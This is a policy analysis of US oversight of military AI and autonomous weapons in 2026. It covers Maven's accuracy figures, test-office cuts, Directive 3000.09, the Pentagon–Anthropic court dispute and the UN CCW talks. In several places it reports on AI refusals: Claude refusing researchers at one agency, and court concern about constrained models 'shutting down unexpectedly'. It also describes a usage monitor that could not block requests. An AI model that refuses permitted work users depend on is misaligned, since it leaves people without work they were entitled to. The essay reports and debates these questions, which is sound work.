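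Neither version shows what kind of mistakes Maven made. Missing a tank and labelling a bus as a tank could both lower the score, but only the second would make the bus a possible target. The figures also compare Maven with analysts, whereas the military uses the two together. An analyst using Maven might score higher than 84%, or lower by trusting it too much.

Both outlets were still using the 2024 figures in March 2026, and no newer official score appears to have replaced them. The software has probably improved since 2024, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Military Times, citing Reuters, reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven an official programme of record in March 2026 and pushed for every service to adopt it by September. The Pentagon may well have based this decision on better figures, but it does not seem to have published them.

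The defence policy law for 2026 provides for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. This might eventually produce comparable scores for different tools. The assessments would be most useful if they distinguished missed targets from false alarms and reported results in bad weather separately.

### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. For autonomous weapons on its oversight list, the office approves operational test plans and judges whether the testing was rigorous enough. Directive 3000.09 leaves the decision to field a weapon to other officials. But because the office reports to Congress as well as the defence secretary, it can make a bad result much harder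 to ignore.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and claimed the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

Estimates of the cut range from half to three-quarters because one counts staff and the other counts authorised civilian positions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff before the cut, including military personnel, so a reduction to 46 was a cut of about half. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, or by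 76%. Some of those positions were presumably vacant, so the staff figure is a better guide to how many people left, and the positions figure is a better guide to how large the office may now become.

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of the 173 programmes on its list. Some staff had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields where they lacked expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It is too early to say how many faults the smaller office has missed.

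Members of the House and Senate armed services committees told Hegseth that the list had shrunk from 265 programmes, in an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). GAO found several reasons for the reduction, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it. The members also complained that the Pentagon had still not provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

For autonomous weapons, the biggest gap may be programmes that were never on the test office's oversight list. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track for new equipment. Cheap drones with frequent software updates seem like natural candidates for this pathway. Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous testing, but without the test office's oversight, the service that wants the weapon mostly evaluates it itself. Staff at the office warned GAO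 that services might use fast-track routes to avoid legally required tests.

The Senate's draft defence bill could widen this gap. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The people testing these weapons would then work for the command responsible for fielding them. They would probably know the technology well but would also be under pressure to approve it.

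### The case for speed

The case for moving faster is serious, because a drone that spends two years in tests may be useless against the jamming at the front. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. When Hegseth announced plans for an autonomous warfare command in September 2026, he argued that the Pentagon's processes were not keeping up with changes in warfare.

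Delay can also lead to deaths, especially when soldiers are waiting for defences. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. This is reasonable, because a base under drone attack may be safer with an imperfect gun than with none. But an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, which could make approval the easier choice even when the evidence is poor.

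Testing can be faster and still be independent. In December 2025 GAO criticised the Pentagon's test policies for failing to involve testers early and test in repeated rounds, which could speed up development. By the following August, the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the cuts to testing staff might get weapons into service sooner, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. If the Pentagon mainly wanted speed, it would have done better to assign some of those testers to projects earlier than to cut them.

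### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 requires three officials to approve the tank-hunting munition before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The munition needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

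Governments check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the weapon stays within the time and area they intended. They also check its legal review and tests. A working group advises them, but all its members must be government employees or serving military personnel. The weapon would need a new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later changed substantially.

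The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban any autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claimed that the Pentagon maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each attack, since the directive sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without further human input.

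Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against objects such as missiles in sudden or very large attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming.

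The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. If the Army planned to let operators choose every tank, it could treat the munition as semi-autonomous even if the hardware could support an autonomous mode. The UN group's definition would be harder to avoid because it is based on what a weapon can do. The services also strongly influence which weapons reach the three officials, because they submit the requests and, when a service asks, the working group advises on whether a weapon needs review. The Pentagon's acquisition rules should require the services to document any exemption, but outsiders don't normally see that document.

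Maven, the software at the centre of the dispute over Minab, probably doesn't need the review either, although an autonomous tank-hunter would. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, and Maven recommends targets for weapons to attack. Even if officials counted it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the first exemption would apply.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Any of the four officials who carry out the review can request a waiver. The waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

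It is hard to know how often anyone uses this process. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the policy, confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (*Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the services had treated every candidate as exempt. The Pentagon has since become less open. It told campaigners in January 2023 that it couldn't comment on specific weapons, Breaking Defense reported, and it gave DefenseScoop a similar answer (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

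### Has the directive changed?

As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public, although the Pentagon could have issued a newer one without publishing it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives little indication of what should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and AI that people can control.

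Gallego worried that a 90-day rewrite would shorten tests or weaken human judgement, and asked what analysis the Pentagon had done. Just Security argued in July that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than a complete overhaul. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's order also keeps responsibility for military AI within the chain of command and gives no role to outside regulators.

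Congress may limit the Pentagon's discretion over autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill would write the existing review into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also require autonomous systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. Investigators would need these records after a disputed attack, but they might not be able to get them. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill would also give the test office a larger role, even though the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

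### What happens after civilians die

If the munition hit a bus, the command that launched it would probably investigate first, as Centcom did after Minab. The findings of that investigation remain unpublished. Investigators would need specialists who can work out who died and why, and the Pentagon now has far fewer of them. Crootof writes that after a 2022 plan, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and that it has since eliminated their posts under Hegseth. Military Times, citing Politico, reported that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had been cut by about 90%, and Centcom's casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

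One person can't investigate many deaths. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war led to a credible report of civilian harm, and each report took a week to assess. One investigator would then need about a year to assess the reports from that day alone.

These specialists are also useful before an attack. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. AI could reduce these mistakes or help people make them faster, and without enough investigators, the military may not learn which is happening. The same research found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. This weakens the argument that protecting civilians hinders fighting, though it doesn't prove that the protection caused the success.

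Relatives of the dead have little power to challenge a military's conclusion. Crootof argues that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental civilian harm, and that there should be a way to compensate victims and hold states accountable. Such a process might also give families a reason to seek the targeting records and somewhere to present them.

### What Congress and the public learn

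The US defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) added legal reviews to that report. It also requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

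This is an improvement because Congress is now told which weapons skipped the senior review. But a notice can arrive a month after the waiver, when soldiers may already have used the weapon. The notice must be unclassified, although the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The section doesn't require anyone to publish the notice. The waiver rule also doesn't cover weapons that a service considers exempt.

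The test office's unclassified annual reports were one of the public's best sources, but by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of them from the office's website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of any annual report that contains restricted material.

Governments have good reason to keep some test results secret. If a report revealed that the munition couldn't recognise tanks in snow, an enemy would know when to move its tanks. Someone could also combine harmless details from many reports to find a weakness that no single report disclosed. But the reports that disappeared had already been public, some for years, so a hostile government could easily have copied them.

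The Pentagon could also release some totals, such as how many weapons have gone through senior review since 2023 and how many the services have exempted. An enemy would learn almost nothing from them about how to defeat a particular weapon, but Congress and the public could see whether the review was stopping any weapons.

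## How does procurement affect who can hold the military to account?

If the Pentagon doesn't publish its test results or investigations, the companies that sell it software might seem a useful second source. They know how their products fail, and they have reputations to protect. But a supplier learns only what its contract and its customer allow. The clearest example is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, because the two sides had to describe their arrangement in court. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, and so do the court papers.)

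### What the seller can see

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes who could see what.

The terms of use barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. A monitor in Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score but couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, the risk scores, or any other logs that might reveal a breach.

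Anthropic also neither ran nor supervised the tests of new Claude models, and only responded to feedback and requests. Pentagon staff and the cloud companies tested each model before the Pentagon approved it, using prompts that resembled real work. They compared the answers with the model's baseline results and with human responses. It is sensible for a buyer not to let a supplier evaluate its own product, but this means that the people who know the model best might never learn how it performed on, for example, a set of target files.

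Trade secrets can also limit what the buyer knows. A company has commercial reasons to withhold its code and training data, so an army might know what it asked the software but not why it got a particular answer. Governments sometimes defend this secrecy, as Türkiye has at the UN. At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

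Subcontracting puts another company between the supplier and the user. Anthropic's Claude reached the Maven Smart System through Palantir, which has staff inside Centcom's headquarters and may therefore know far more than Anthropic about how officers used it. A member of Congress who wants to know what Claude did on a particular day might have to ask Anthropic, Palantir and Centcom, and each could say that another holds the records.

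The US government can make rules that apply further down this chain. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, requires contractors to check a federal database for banned suppliers and to report any banned product that they or their subcontractors use in government work. The clause covers whose software a contractor uses, so it wouldn't help anyone find out what that software did in an attack.

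Buying equipment quickly can also weaken oversight. The Pentagon's independent test office oversees few of the department's fast-track projects. For the rest, the service buying the equipment and its manufacturer may be the only ones who know how well it works.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed a lot of military work, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That autumn, while they discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

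Anthropic gave different reasons for its positions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model might overcome that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

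On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both essential and a danger to national security.

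Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the two forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the argument was about who had the right to forbid these uses, not about any plan to attempt them.

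But Anthropic had good reason to want more than a spokesman's assurance, since the Pentagon already has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, is one of the officials who must approve such weapons before formal development begins.

Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

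Hegseth allowed up to six months for a transition. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* reported in March that the military was still using Claude daily in the war with Iran. The Pentagon evidently depended on Claude so heavily that it kept using it in a war after declaring it a risk. Anthropic also depended on the government, and says the risk designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other suppliers might now hesitate to ask what the military did with their software.

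### The ruling in California

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation based on Section 3252, a law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Claude could contain back doors and that Anthropic might alter it during a military operation. The government had largely abandoned this argument by the time Lin ruled. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

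The remaining claim, that the government couldn't trust Anthropic, rested mainly on the company's criticism of the Pentagon in the press. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required. But she rejected a separation-of-powers claim and accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

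### The ruling in Washington

The other designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation in April. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined him.

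The 2018 law applies to "any person" who might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulation in the plain sense of the word, because it changes how Claude works. Anthropic's motive made no difference. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

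The majority also thought Hegseth's fears were reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential military operation would break its terms.

Lin's account makes both incidents look weaker. The first seems to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve it. In the second, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to another software vendor. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic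 did not object to that use.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe reports that she thought the 2018 law required malicious intent, just as Section 3252 does, so Hegseth had used it unlawfully. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but that looks like a slip, since it would have been a reason to join the majority.)

The wording gives some support to both readings. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. But "maliciously" describes only one item in the list, and Congress wouldn't have needed the word if the whole list implied malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

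The majority's reading also covers many ordinary business decisions. The Pentagon could presumably label a manufacturer a supply-chain risk for programming its drones not to fly near airports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether the label could apply to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

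| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes, and Anthropic didn't | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No, because they wouldn't have changed the decision |
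| What happened to the designation? | Lin struck it down | It stands |

The two statutes explain why the courts disagreed about intent, but not why they drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted from largely the same events. Hegseth's ultimatum was explicitly about the contract, so Anthropic's refusal clearly mattered. But a contract dispute doesn't require banning every military contractor from unrelated business with Anthropic, and Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". Lin seems to explain the wider ban better, even if refusing the clause would have been enough to lose Anthropic the contract.

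On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

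For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban. The exclusion may not yet be fully in force, since Steptoe noted in mid-October that the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal order it needs to apply it broadly.

### Should a vendor be able to say no?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the institute's brief for the government, which argued that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the public. The brief added that a vendor's power to withhold technology can be dangerous even if the vendor means no harm.

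Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting supports this worry. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because no commander should have to wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

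The government's second argument is that it needs tools that work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. That would be a serious fault, but the Pentagon could test for it. If testers gave Claude Gov 3,000 realistic requests and it refused none, the true refusal rate would probably be below about 0.1%. A force making 10,000 requests a day might still face up to ten refusals, so it would need a backup for urgent requests.

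A new contract wouldn't solve this problem. The customer had promised to observe Anthropic's two limits on Claude Gov, but nothing in the software enforced them. Even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause, a model whose training made it refuse certain requests would have kept refusing them until the company trained a new one.

The democratic argument would also be stronger if Congress had set the limits. In practice, "all lawful uses" leaves military lawyers to decide what is lawful, under a directive the Pentagon can rewrite. This arrangement gives elected officials the final say in principle, but voters can't judge decisions they don't learn about.

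Anthropic's argument about reliability deserves some weight, because developers see failures that customers may not, and the company lost a large contract by sticking to it. Published tests of Claude on military tasks would make the argument more convincing. Anthropic's argument about legitimacy is weaker as a basis for public policy. A company may refuse to sell something it thinks is wrong, but nobody elected it to decide how a country fights, and a competitor might set worse limits. Anthropic also gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, which suggests that a vendor's limits are not a very stable safeguard.

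Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics at Oxford, told Channel 4 News that international humanitarian law should set the moral boundaries, rather than Amodei or the Pentagon. She is right about where the rules should come from, but someone still has to check whether the military follows them.

When Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms, they could simply have stopped doing business with each other, without anyone calling the company a threat to national security. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

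### Neither contract would show what happened at Minab

In June 2026 Amodei said he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike on the Minab school. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

He is probably right about the policy, since a Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates isn't an autonomous weapon. But he was describing how the system is supposed to work. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so it couldn't tell whether the officers involved had weighed Claude's output or simply accepted it. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News in March that Claude hadn't drawn up lists of targets. The source may have known this from the system's design, or from someone at Palantir or the Pentagon, but Anthropic couldn't have confirmed it from its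 own records.

If an officer had instead connected Claude to a drone and let it choose whom to attack, that would have broken Anthropic's terms. The company would have found out only if a whistleblower, a journalist or the Pentagon revealed it. Anthropic could then have complained or gone to court, but it would have needed the Pentagon's records to prove its case. The limit might still have made military lawyers more cautious and given a whistleblower a clear rule to cite.

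A lawful-use clause is even harder to check from outside. Showing that an officer broke it requires proof that the use was illegal, which usually takes more evidence than proving that a machine chose a target. After the Minab strike, a supplier with such a clause would have had no better access to the target file than the UN's investigators did.

### The terms that rivals accepted

Hegseth's January order applies to every AI supplier, so any company that signs a new Pentagon contract should have to accept the lawful-use clause. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within about a day of the break with Anthropic.

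OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his view isn't worth much without evidence. Some employees of OpenAI and Google also had doubts about the Pentagon's approach, and filed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic.

A safety layer could be software that refuses certain requests, records them for review, or does both. Refusals might prevent some misuse, but the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that the Pentagon could treat them as a supply-chain risk. Records would let OpenAI check whether the military was keeping to the terms, but only if its staff could read them and understand what the requests were for. Claude Gov also had a monitor, but Anthropic received no information from it.

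Palantir is probably better placed than either company, because its staff work alongside the people using Maven. But it has more to lose from an embarrassing disclosure, since customers and investigators might blame its own software.

### When the government owns the supplier

STM, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, is not an independent supplier. The Turkish state owns it, and Turkey's armed forces are among its customers. Its chief executive could explain how the drone was meant to work, but others held the settings and flight logs from Libya.

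The Turkish government owned STM, the drones' manufacturer, and supported the forces in Libya that used them, so neither the government nor STM had much reason to publish anything that might embarrass the other. Turkey gave the UN's investigators little help.

Anthropic had a reason to fight its customer in public, and much of what outsiders know about Claude Gov comes from the lawsuits that followed. An independent supplier can therefore add to oversight even when it can't monitor how the military uses its product. But this requires a company willing to risk billions of dollars and a dispute serious enough to reach court.

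### Who else could read the records?

A contract could do more for accountability by giving someone other than the military and the supplier access to records of the model's use. It could require the military to keep every prompt and answer connected with an attack for several years, along with the version of the model that produced the answers. Inspectors with security clearances, working for Congress or an independent office, could read these records after a disputed strike. The supplier wouldn't need to see anything classified, and commanders wouldn't need anyone's permission during an operation.

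The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. But suppliers could report only the incidents they knew about, and Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had been involved at Minab. An inspector with access to stored prompts could have searched them for the site's name and coordinates, and would probably have had an answer within a day.

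## Can international rules work without full verification?

No treaty entitles an outside inspector to read a military's targeting records, but autonomous weapons are still subject to law. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* affirms that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law apply to them. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded market to attack whatever it finds breaks the ban on indiscriminate attacks, even if software picks the victims. But governments have never agreed on a treaty specifically about autonomous weapons.

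States have mostly tried to write a rule on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Anews notes that the convention already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol would need consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block it.

### What the experts agreed in September

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a non-binding set of "elements of an instrument", meaning possible parts of an agreement. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the following week that the work had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

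The most important element is the definition. The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) described weapons combined with other technology that are together capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. Shortly before the group adopted the final version, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, according to the UN transcript of that session. A drone sold as remotely piloted therefore still meets the definition if a software setting lets it find and attack targets on its own. But the definition also covers that drone when its crew approves every attack, so a future treaty would need separate rules on how armies may use it.

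The report also affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. The Red Cross welcomed the report's statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

It is less clear that the governments agreed on what they were adopting. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises this doubt about the definition in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?" Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that wherever the text uses "must", it only restates obligations a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the paragraph on legal reviews of weapons may require nothing new of it. She also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

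### What disappeared on the last night

The draft that went into the final session would have done more for verification. According to the ICRC, this July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate. Traceability matters most after a disputed attack, because it lets someone reconstruct how the weapon came to strike what it did.

On 3 September, Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Those safeguards were gone by the end of the next night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits all four terms, along with earlier references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Brazil complained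 that reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every earlier version.

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a Washington Post investigation found that diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked campaigners to leave. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. Norway gave a milder explanation, saying that some measures had not reached "sufficient maturity in time".

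The countries that objected had a reasonable legal point. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard all of the draft's terminology as agreed language in humanitarian law, and the United States wanted the text to separate existing law from everything else. But the group could have recommended traceability without calling it law. The Pentagon adopted "traceable" and "reliable" as two of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020, so it presumably considers both achievable and may have been more worried about an international obligation to meet them.

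The Post also reports that the two delegations removed a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. That is an odd rule for weapons that, by definition, can pick targets without a person. The Post may be loosely describing another dropped provision, mentioned by Norway, that would have required a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and target parameters.

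In den Bosch said the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. That understanding is useful before an attack, but it doesn't create a record of what the weapon did. According to the interpreter's translation, France's delegate listed "verification measures" among the text's contents. The phrase may have meant legal reviews, since no other delegate who discussed the text that morning described a duty to report to other states or admit investigators. The Red Cross thought the report mostly restated general principles and lacked the operational guidance that developers and armies need.

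### The November compromise

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead told the expert group to work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something much weaker.

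The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts can still draft treaty language, but a government that dislikes the result can say in 2028 that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "not closed", Anews reported.

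The same conference was supposed to review how states had implemented the convention and its existing protocols, but procedural disagreements prevented the review. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the CCW to police a much more secretive technology.

The United States opposed a binding mandate in November. In September it had praised the definition and asked for several more years of work, with expert subgroups on particular legal and technical issues. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. Russia said that existing law was sufficient, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks to block tougher limits.

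Lex International, a campaign group quoted in News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, also counts India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. India said in September that the group needed time to keep deliberating and that rules should not impede legitimate research. China said only that it wanted a mandate everyone could accept.

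Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. In September, 76 states backed negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, or 55% of all parties to the convention. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted more than 95 supporting states during the November conference. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such a vote commits a government to very little, and states outside the CCW can take part. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though Ukrainian officials say the country has used autonomous drones.

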